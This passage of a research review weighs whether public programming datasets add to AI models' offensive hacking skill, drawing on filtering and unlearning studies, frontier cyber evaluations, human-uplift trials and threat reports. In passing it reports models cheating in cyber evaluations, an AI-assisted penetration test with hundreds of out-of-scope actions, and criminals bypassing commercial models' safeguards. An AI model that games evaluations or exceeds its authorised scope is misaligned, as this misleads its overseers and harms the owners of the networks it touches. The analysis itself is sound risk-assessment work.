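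Roland and colleagues come closest to a filtering experiment on security. Besides virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, they removed papers on computer security, networking and operating systems, about 40 million tokens, from the training data of models with 800 million parameters. They kept code in languages other than Lisp. On the material they kept, the filtered models performed as well as an unfiltered model that was 99 percent of the way through its training, so filtering did very little harm there. In a series of models up to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened as the models grew.

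That 99 percent is weak evidence about coding, because code made up only 15 percent of the training data and web text 83 percent, so a noticeable loss in code could barely change the average. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they wrote programs or carried out attacks. They also removed academic papers, but losing exploit code and worked examples would probably hurt an attacker more.

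Other researchers have tried unlearning, which means training a finished model to forget something it knows. The usual test is WMDP-Cyber, the security counterpart of WMDP-Bio, which has 1,987 questions and a collection of security documents for the model to forget. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) could lower a 7-billion-parameter model's score by only about 3 to 5 percentage points without seriously damaging its other abilities. Harsher settings lowered the score further, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, collapsed.

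To find out why, Hu and colleagues checked whether a key word from each correct answer appeared anywhere in the documents. It did for 92.9 percent of the biology questions and 46.1 percent of the security questions. The security figure overstates how relevant the documents were. Hu and colleagues read five of the security matches closely, and four were coincidences, such as the word "address" in a passage about network hardware matching a question about memory. They estimate that a model could have learned the answers to only 10 to 15 percent of the security questions from the documents. Five is a very small sample, and they did not check the biology matches in the same way, so the contrast between the two subjects is only suggestive.

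One of the four coincidences involves a question about what a short C program prints. Answering it requires following the program step by step, an ordinary programming skill that can be learned without a collection of hacking documents. *SHRED* takes the small drop in scores as a sign that the benchmark measures ability in the field more than memory of particular texts.

A different method appears to do much better. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that the model's WMDP-Cyber score fell from 43.1 to 26.5 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, while its MMLU score fell by less than a point. The method steers the model's internal state as it runs but doesn't change the weights, so someone who has downloaded them can run the model without the steering.

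A score that close to chance may also be too low. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a check of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions by hand, in which 20 turned out to test harmless knowledge, such as which command changes a file's permissions. A model that had lost only the dangerous knowledge should still answer those 20 as well as before. For a model that starts at 43.1 percent, the expected score would be

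(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.431) / 128 ≈ 0.278,

or 27.8 percent. The reported 26.5 is slightly lower, which hints that some everyday computing knowledge went too, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

Both unlearning experiments checked for side effects with MMLU, which cannot detect a modest loss of programming ability. They therefore show that security knowledge can be suppressed to some extent, but not how much this reduces ordinary coding ability.

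### How far biology carries over to code

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Much hazardous biology is precise knowledge of this kind. A model is unlikely to work out which mutations help a virus spread through the air from unrelated text, so a filter that finds the virology papers catches most of the relevant material.

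Some hacking also depends on facts, such as the commands of a particular attack tool or the details of a known vulnerability. A model that has never seen these facts will not know them, but they are the easiest part of hacking for an agent to look up, and the open-book test suggests that a filtered model could then use them.

The rest depends on understanding programs. To find a flaw in a file parser, a model has to follow how data move through the code, identify what the author assumed about the input, and work out what happens when the assumption is false. A programmer who fixes a crash in the same parser does nearly all of this. No filter can remove the data that teach these shared skills without removing much of what makes a coding model useful. Filtering single tokens would not help, because an exploit consists largely of the same function calls and arithmetic as any other program. Rathi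 and Radford say that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, and that text can improve an ability without containing the knowledge a classifier looks for.

Results from one recent model are consistent with this view. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer removed exploit collections, malware source code and descriptions of attackers' working methods from Beam's training data. After testing Beam on 50 capture-the-flag challenges, the developer still judged its ability to attack on its own "competent but clearly bounded". Without an unfiltered version for comparison, nobody can tell how much the filtering weakened this ability, or whether Beam's remaining skill came from ordinary code or from security material that the filter missed.

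Harmful and ordinary knowledge overlap in biology too, though less than in code. Token filtering made Rathi and Radford's model slightly worse at ordinary biology, and WMDP-Bio does not test the laboratory skill needed to make a weapon. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, because it is so closely tied to defensive work. Still, the biology results are a better guide to security datasets than to programming datasets, because they suggest that a large body of specialised text can teach a model things it will not learn elsewhere. A set of contest problems teaches skills that the model also learns from the rest of its code, so removing it should weaken the model much less.

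### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test would train models with and without a programming dataset and give them the same offensive tasks. The models should have the same design and train on the same number of tokens, with other code replacing the omitted dataset. The researchers would also have to remove copies of the dataset's contents from the rest of the corpus. Deleting only the official CodeContests files, for example, would leave many of the same problems in the corpus, because most were already on the public web.

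Four models would say much more than two. Let P stand for the programming dataset and K for security text, and let S be the share of offensive tasks that a model solves. The researchers would train one model with both, one with each alone, and one with neither. The effect of the programming dataset is then

S(P, K) − S(K)

when the model has read about security, and

S(P) − S(neither)

when it has not. If only the first is large, programming practice helps an attacker mainly by making security knowledge usable. If both are large, general coding skill is enough to improve offence. If both are near zero while the models with P write clearly better software, practice at programming has not carried over to hacking. A fifth model, trained on an older public dataset instead of P, would show whether the new one adds anything to what attackers already have.

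Attackers rarely pretrain a model, so the researchers should also fine-tune the models trained without P on increasing amounts of it, and record how much they need to match the models trained with it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) provides a template from biology, covering several model sizes and levels of filtering and measuring the computing power needed to recover the lost ability.

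The main obstacle is model size, because the models must be good enough to solve some offensive tasks, or every score will be zero. In the Cyber-Zero experiments, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 solved about 11 percent of the CTF tasks without special training. O'Brien and colleagues' models are similar in size but were not trained to compete with the best of their class, so they might solve almost none. Detecting a difference of a few points would also take well over a thousand tasks and several training runs of each model.

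A version that needs less compute would start from a partly trained model whose training data are public and repeat only the final stage, with and without P. In *Deep Ignorance*, that stage was 50 billion tokens, about a tenth of the total. A null result would show that P added little to a model that could already program, which is what almost anyone who downloads a model today starts with. It would not prove that programming data never contribute to offensive skill, because the model would already have seen a great deal of code, perhaps including some of the same problems.

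## Offensive skill in models trained for general coding

The fine-tuning experiments found little sign that ordinary coding data make a model better at hacking, but they used small models and small datasets. The best evidence that coding and hacking ability grow together comes from the largest models, which developers train on far more code. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model much better at hacking than its predecessors. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model for these skills. It attributes them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and says that the same improvements made the model better at patching flaws.

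### Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was good at finding and fixing vulnerabilities but could almost never exploit them. Carlini and colleagues tested this with flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. It turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and partly succeeded in 29 more cases.

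A broader test used about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 places where the code takes in data. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash from each run on five levels, from a simple crash to complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6's highest result was the third level, which it reached once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the lowest two levels and a handful at the next two, and it reached the fifth level on ten fully patched targets.

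*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference on ExploitGym. The table also shows the two models' results on The Last Ones, the simulated company network built by the AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |
| OSS-Fuzz targets fully controlled | 0 | 10 |
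| ExploitGym exploits, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| Average steps on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

The two models were much closer on CyberGym, which only requires a model to trigger a known flaw. Anthropic reported scores of 67 percent for Opus 4.6 and 83 percent for Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses an updated 74 percent for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months.

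Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview had become much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations in May 2026 were 262 percent above their 2025 level, but Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for them. On curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

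Finding flaws is close to ordinary debugging. Mythos Preview found one in FFmpeg, a widely used video library that keeps a table of which section of a video frame each block of pixels belongs to. One number in the table means "no section". Real videos have only a few sections per frame, but a specially made file can have so many that one gets that number, and the program then writes outside its memory. Human reviewers and fuzzers had missed the mistake for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit.

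Writing exploits takes more than debugging skill, or Opus 4.6 would have been better at it. Part of the difference may be reliability over many steps. If an exploit takes 20 steps and all of them must succeed, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time finishes about 1 percent of its exploits (0.80²⁰), while one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes about 36 percent (0.95²⁰). A model that became more reliable at ordinary programming could therefore go from almost never succeeding to succeeding often without learning any new hacking techniques. This makes Anthropic's explanation plausible, but training on security tasks could have produced the same jump.

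### The AI Security Institute's later tests

AISI's own tests confirm the jump. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73 percent of the time. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, an industrial range, in three of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

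OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon performed about as well as the first version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On expert tasks, gentic.news reports scores of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains are not limited to one family of models. If the gains had come from something unique to Anthropic's training, a competitor would probably have needed longer to match them. Two companies reached this level within weeks of each other, which fits a general cause better, though both may also have trained on similar security material.

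AISI also tracks how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that models can complete. In February 2026, it estimated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for tasks that frontier models complete 80 percent of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

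The December 2026 tests on Zero Energy showed another large improvement. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's designers had considered likely attacks and reviewed its security. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, though a setup error had given the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

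The security company Irregular found a smaller gap between the two generations. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on simulated end-to-end attacks rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On the hard challenges, which involve real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 17 to 39 percent. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

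The exact scores are somewhat uncertain. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and it has also shown that the limit on computing power affects how capable a model appears. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the intended flaw. Opus 4.6 captured 36, including 15 through the intended flaw, so Mythos Preview scored much higher on either count.

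### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI article, says that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made. A company can truthfully say that it did not explicitly train a skill even if its data contain plenty of relevant material, such as published solutions to hacking challenges. Almost any large software project's history includes security fixes, sometimes with a test that triggers the flaw, so bug-fixing tasks drawn from that history can give a model practice in security even if nobody chose them for that purpose.

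Carlini and colleagues concentrated on zero-day vulnerabilities, which are previously undiscovered flaws, partly because a model cannot have memorised them. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Cheng and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on 12 attacks on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and it succeeded on all of them. These attacks were all reported after its training data ended. Memorised answers therefore cannot explain these results, but a model can still learn general techniques from security text and use them on new targets.

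Several things also changed at once. Anthropic attributes the offensive skill to improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and does not estimate how much each contributed. Model size, private training data and the amount of reinforcement learning may have changed too. Nobody outside the company can separate these effects, and Anthropic did not train a second Mythos Preview without a particular programming dataset. In the four-model experiment proposed above, Mythos Preview would probably be the model trained on both programming data and security text, so it provides only one of the four scores needed.

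### Coding and hacking scores across models

If coding ability drives hacking ability, models that are better at one should also be better at the other. AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking on coding, hacking, science and mathematics. CAISI found only a modest improvement over DeepSeek V3.1 in every subject, and said this was particularly true of cyber and mathematics. That hints that hacking ability may follow reasoning at least as closely as it follows coding, but a comparison of two models is very weak evidence.

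A comparison of many models would be better, but a strong correlation would not settle the question either. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any two skills will be correlated. If coding and hacking scores each have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, perhaps measured by mathematics and science tests, and are not otherwise connected, their correlation with each other will still be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

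The partial correlation removes the part that general ability explains:

r(C, H | G) = [r(C, H) − r(C, G) r(H, G)] / √[(1 − r(C, G)²)(1 − r(H, G)²)].

If the correlation between coding and hacking were 0.85 instead of 0.81, the partial correlation would be about 0.21. So a strong correlation can leave only a weak link that is specific to coding. Even that link might exist because companies that collect more programming data also collect more security data. Models whose coding ability doesn't match their general ability are more useful cases, such as the two coding models in *Feyospace-v1*. One of them became much worse at hacking than the model it came from.

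Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Coding skill is evidently more closely connected to finding and fixing flaws than to exploiting them.

### Why small fine-tuning experiments gave a different answer

The Mythos Preview results are compatible with the finding that SWE-agent-LM was worse at hacking than a general model. Training on software repair seems to have given SWE-agent-LM rigid habits. Frontier developers instead train models on many kinds of code, tools and problems together, so no single format dominates. That broad training can improve skills that hacking also requires, such as reading unfamiliar programs and recovering from mistakes.

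Another reason for the difference is that per-step success rates compound over a long task. If fine-tuning raises a small model's success rate per step from 50 to 60 percent, its chance of completing 20 steps rises from about one in a million to one in 27,000, a change too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. The same ten-point gain would take a model that started at 85 percent from finishing 4 percent of its attempts to finishing 36 percent. Experiments on small models can therefore miss an effect that would be visible in a large one. But this doesn't explain why SWE-agent-LM did badly on short high-school exercises. A large model is also less likely to gain ten points per step from a single public dataset.

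A frontier model's coding data as a whole probably contributes a great deal to its hacking ability, but adding one more programming dataset to a finished model probably contributes very little. Both kinds of evidence are consistent with this. Someone deciding whether to publish a dataset needs to know how much that dataset would add, and the Mythos Preview results provide almost no evidence about that.

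### How far behind open-weight models are

An attacker cannot download Mythos Preview or GPT-6.2 Astra, and their developers can monitor and block users. Nobody can revoke access to an open-weight model once an attacker has downloaded it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, finds that open-weight models lag closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025.

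AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short security tasks, ranging from tasks for people with some technical background to tasks for experts. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5. AISI puts less weight on the ranges because it has fewer of them. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

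The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with little money can therefore make far more attempts with V4-Pro than with Opus 4.5, at least on tasks V4-Pro can solve.

Open-weight models lag further behind closed models at writing exploits. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on the cyber range The Last Ones, one more than Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of about five months. It also completed the range once in ten attempts, just over three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed it. But on ExploitBench, which has 41 real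 vulnerabilities from the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never achieved a full exploit, while the most capable closed models averaged 20.

So, as AISI acknowledges, the 4-to-7-month figure cannot predict when an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview at exploit writing. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at that level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness. If so, training on a stronger model's answers may improve ordinary coding more than exploit writing, and published collections of such answers would help attackers less than their effect on coding scores suggests.

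### What a rising baseline does to a dataset's value

Each stronger open-weight model raises S₀, the score an attacker can reach without the dataset, so the dataset helps attackers only if it improves the newest models. The gain may shrink as base models get stronger, but the evidence is mixed.

The uplift can also be expressed as time. If the length of tasks that open-weight models can handle doubles every T months, a dataset that increases it by a fraction g is worth

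T × log₂(1 + g)

months of ordinary progress. Suppose that open models improve at the rate AISI estimated for the frontier, so that T is 4.7, and that a dataset lets the best open model handle tasks 10 percent longer. The dataset is then worth about 0.65 months, or 20 days. After that, attackers would have had an equally good model anyway. A dataset that doubled the length of the tasks would be worth the full 4.7 months.

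A few weeks can still matter. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If that gap is 4 to 7 months, bringing an open model forward by one month would shorten it by between a seventh and a quarter.

This is also the main way that publishing good programming data could help attackers more than the fine-tuning experiments suggest. A company that makes open-weight models could include the dataset in its next training run, and attackers would download the resulting model without having to train anything themselves. Experiments that fine-tune today's models do not measure this effect, because the dataset changes the next base model. They also do not measure the combined effect of many published datasets and training recipes, which may be partly why the lag narrowed.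 AISI does not say why it narrowed, and more computing power, better training methods or distillation from closed models could equally be responsible.

Any one dataset is likely to have a small effect. The attacker's baseline depends on the best open-weight model, so a dataset that only helps a smaller developer catch up with GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 doesn't change that baseline. The developers of the leading open models have large private datasets and can generate more data. A published dataset would improve the best open models only if it taught them something their developers' own data did not.

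## Trials with people and reports of real attacks

A high benchmark score does not show how much a model would help someone break into a company's network, because that person still has to decide what to ask, recognise wrong answers and keep going after failures. Researchers can measure this help by giving people the same hacking tasks with and without a model. Reports of real attacks add to this evidence by showing which models criminals and spies choose for themselves.

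### Trials with chatbots

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial that Meta ran on its own staff for the release of Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model. Half of the 62 volunteers were experts in offensive security, and the rest had technical jobs but no such expertise. Each spent an hour attacking a practice target using search engines but no language model, then an hour attacking a different target of similar difficulty with Llama's help. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed.

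With the model, novices completed 22 percent more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each, while experts completed 6 percent fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished all the phases on either target. Results varied so much from person to person that the trial could have detected only a large effect. Everyone also used the model second, after an hour of practice, which would make it look more helpful than it was. Other problems would make it look less helpful. Some volunteers may have been short of time because the second hour ran into their meetings, and some may have waited for long answers to finish so that the observers would have the complete output.

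In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied the least skilled attackers, who mostly rely on code written by other people. They compared novices who had code written by mid-2025 models with novices who had only the internet. Across 101 attempts by 38 people at eight tasks, those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95 percent interval of 0.16 to 1.71. They did better on seven of the eight tasks, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. In a separate analysis of the effect on each task, they also did better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

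Weaker participants seemed to benefit most. Among people who completed tasks in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 percent of the gap to the top performers. Part of this gain may be regression to the mean, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time, even without help.

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a larger trial from the research organisation RAND. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the three attack chains, almost nobody completed the harder ones, even with AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5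 points among people with technical backgrounds.

Most of the estimates of uplift were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because dividing 157 people by skill and by access to AI leaves small groups. Suppose that 38 percent of 40 novices with AI completed the chain, compared with 20 percent of 40 novices without it. The margin of error on that 18-point difference would be nearly 20 points, so the result would be compatible with both no benefit and a very large one.

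Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. If that is right, AI may increase the number of people who attempt attacks as well as their chance of success.

The models also refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40 percent of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker using an open-weight model without such safeguards would not face these refusals, so trials with hosted models can understate how much AI would help that attacker.

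### Trials with agents

The RAND results were soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck. In the earlier trial, people had up to eight hours with a chatbot and still failed the harder challenges.

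This follow-up had no control group, and both the models and how people used them had changed, so it cannot separate the effect of better models from the effect of letting a model run commands itself. But it shows that an attacker with Claude Code would gain almost nothing on these challenges from a better-trained model.

According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, in a three-day competition with 36 challenges. Experienced teams became much more productive with agents, while less skilled teams did worse. This is the reverse of the pattern in the two trials with novices. However, the company did not randomly assign teams to use agents, so the teams with agents may have differed in other ways.

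The clearest evidence of uplift comes from a trial in China, reported in *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attack meant to find a network's weaknesses. They matched the participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one person in each pair to use Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each participant had eight hours with an identical copy of the network. The researchers scored each finding from 1 to 8 for severity. They also ran the agent once without a person.

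| Result | Without AI | With AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Actions outside the permitted scope | 8 | 505 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both the higher score and more findings, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The share of people who reached the internal network differed by 50 percentage points between the two groups, with a 95 percent interval of about 24 to 76 points if the groups are treated as independent. But the highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI.

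The agent alone scored higher than the average person who used it, but it did not get beyond the internet-facing part of the network. Yu and colleagues conclude that going deeper remained difficult without a person. A single run is weak support for this, because an agent that could go deeper in half its runs might easily have failed in this one.

Fifteen of the 20 people with AI also took at least one out-of-scope action, compared with 2 of the 20 without. Such actions are a serious problem for a professional tester. A criminal has no permitted scope, though stray activity could still alert the network's defenders.

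### How large a trial of a dataset would have to be

None of these trials tested a model that researchers had trained on a particular released dataset. The models may have learned from public programming datasets during their original training, but no trial compared them with versions that had not. A trial could make this comparison by giving each group a differently trained copy of the same base model.

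Such a trial would need many people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

people, where p is the typical success rate. With p at 50 percent, detecting a 50-point difference takes about 16 people per group. A 10-point difference takes about 390, and a 3-point difference about 4,400. Matching participants and giving each person several tasks would reduce these numbers, but a trial with 40 people could not detect the small effect that one more collection of programming exercises would probably have.

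Trials of whole models can still suggest a limit on how much one training dataset helps people. If an entire model hardly helps them with a task, one dataset used to train it probably does not help much either. This was somewhat reassuring when people got little help from chatbots, but it is much less so now that agents can more than double a tester's score.

### Which models attackers use

Many attackers in public reports use commercial models that somebody else runs. The November 2025 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes attackers deploying malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. The May 2026 edition gives a more detailed example, an Android program called PROMPTSPY that sent a description of the victim's screen to one of Google's hosted Gemini models and acted on the reply. Its makers needed access to a model but did not have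 to train one.

Attackers register accounts automatically and rotate through free trials to get that access. By September 2026, Google was also seeing hackers steal credentials for proprietary models, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Underground prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled during 2026, according to National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. The same article describes an intruder who set up AI services in a victim's cloud account and then looked for more graphics processors. These can train models as well as run them, but the article does not mention training.

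In October 2025, OpenAI reported that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods to work faster, rather than gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Anthropic scores misuse of its service by risk, and found that the most dangerous users stood out by the techniques they asked about. It expects the software that attackers build around a model to become more important, because it can link the stages of an attack without a person. Anthropic gave the maximum risk score of 100 to a spying campaign it disrupted in November 2025, which it cites as a stark example of this change.

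Some attackers use open models. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about recent attacks by AI agents. The attackers combined agent software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The centre saw no new kinds of weakness in these attacks, and no tools that a typical attacker would have lacked. The change it saw was in how quickly, persistently and cheaply the attackers could work. The warning does not specify whether the attackers ran the open models themselves, or whether they had trained them further.

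The November 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a move from simple prompting to groups of autonomous agents. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one such system exploited flaws without human input. Software makers had already issued patches for those flaws. Selena Larson of the security company Proofpoint told Coker (2026), in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*, that attackers' use of AI had led to many mistakes and that she saw little evidence of greater sophistication. These accounts are compatible, because an automated attack on a known flaw can be fast without being sophisticated.

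### Criminal products and claims about their training

Criminals also sell AI services to one another, and some claim their models were built for hacking. WormGPT appeared on underground forums in 2023, and its seller claimed to have trained it on data about malware. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined two later products sold under the WormGPT name. One ran on xAI's commercial model Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Cato concluded that the sellers had adapted these models mainly with hidden instructions, but it did not rule out some fine-tuning on illicit data.

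Xanthorox is a clearer case of false advertising. It was advertised as "bespoke" and "self-hosted", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated this claim, citing Xanthorox as an example of a specialised model built for offensive operations on private infrastructure. Google found that the service depended on commercial models whose safeguards the sellers had bypassed. Gemini was one of them, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

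Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, since customers will pay more for a secret hacking model than for resold access to a chatbot. Researchers who looked at these products did not confirm the claims of special training. But the sample is small, and a state agency that trained a good hacking model would have no reason to sell it.

Professional testers also mostly use general tools. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, of whom 159 had used language models for this work in the past year. Of those 159, 54 percent mainly used general coding agents such as Claude Code, and 21 percent mainly used agents made for penetration testing. The respondents came from security communities and personal contacts, so they may not be typical. Still, if most legal testers prefer general coding agents, most attackers may well do so too.

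### A security dataset used without training

The closest documented case to an attacker training on a public dataset comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 tracker, which describes attackers experimenting with a public add-on for Claude Code. The add-on draws on more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases that WooYun, a Chinese platform for reporting security flaws, collected between 2010 and 2016. It gives the model relevant knowledge while the model examines a program, but it doesn't train the model or change its weights.

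Google thinks this can direct a model towards flaws it would otherwise miss. Google does not report a successful attack that depended on the add-on, or measure how much it improved the model's performance. Even so, the case shows that a dataset can help someone who cannot train a model, and fine-tuning experiments do not measure that kind of help.

This matters much more for security datasets than for programming datasets. A record of a real vulnerability can help an attacker decide what to look for in similar software. A solved contest problem in the model's prompt would rarely give an attacker useful information about a target, and current models can already solve most such problems.

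### What the lack of a documented case is worth

None of the attacks described above is known to have involved a model trained on a public programming or security dataset. This is more reassuring if such training would probably have been discovered.

Let d be the probability that public reports would reveal the practice if it existed. Finding no such report multiplies the odds that it exists by 1 − d. An initial estimate of 50 percent falls to about 9 percent if d is 90 percent, but only to about 49 percent if d is 5 percent.

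There are good reasons to think d is low. An attacker can download a public dataset along with thousands of legitimate users and train a model on private or rented machines. The attack may leave behind commands, network traffic and malicious code, but these don't show what data the model was trained on. Even identifying the model can be difficult. In one case, Google was highly confident that criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, because the code had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Google did not think they had used Gemini, but it did not identify the model they had used, and an investigator who cannot identify the model is unlikely to identify its training data.

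AI companies also see mainly what happens on their own services, so their reports contain many cases of misuse of those services. De Gregorio notes that activity on open-weight models can go unrecorded and is hard to trace to a particular model. Google's reports also use evidence from investigations of break-ins, but those investigations start from the attack and may never reach the attacker's own computers.

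Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed records of prompts that Cisco's Talos security group had collected from attackers' computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. This evidence does not depend on the AI companies, but the analysis covers only cloud-based AI, so it would miss an attacker who trained and ran a model privately.

Distillation from a hosted model is easier to detect than training on a public dataset, which requires no contact with the company that runs the model. Distillation requires sending the model a large number of questions, and Google says it looks for this kind of activity on Gemini.

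The lack of a known case is better evidence against a widespread practice than against a rare one. Suppose each attacker who trains on a public dataset has a 1 percent chance of being found out. The chance that none is found out is about 95 percent with five such attackers and about 5 percent with 300. This assumes that the discoveries are independent, which is optimistic because the same gaps in detection could hide all 300.

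Direct examinations of criminal products are therefore more informative than the general lack of reports. Training on special data would have been a selling point for WormGPT and Xanthorox, and researchers could look for signs of it. The market for stolen accounts also suggests that many attackers would rather use a strong commercial model than improve a weaker one, though rising prices may just reflect more people using AI. Neither kind of evidence reveals much about a well-funded group that trains its own models and keeps them secret.

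## How publishing a dataset differs from publishing weights

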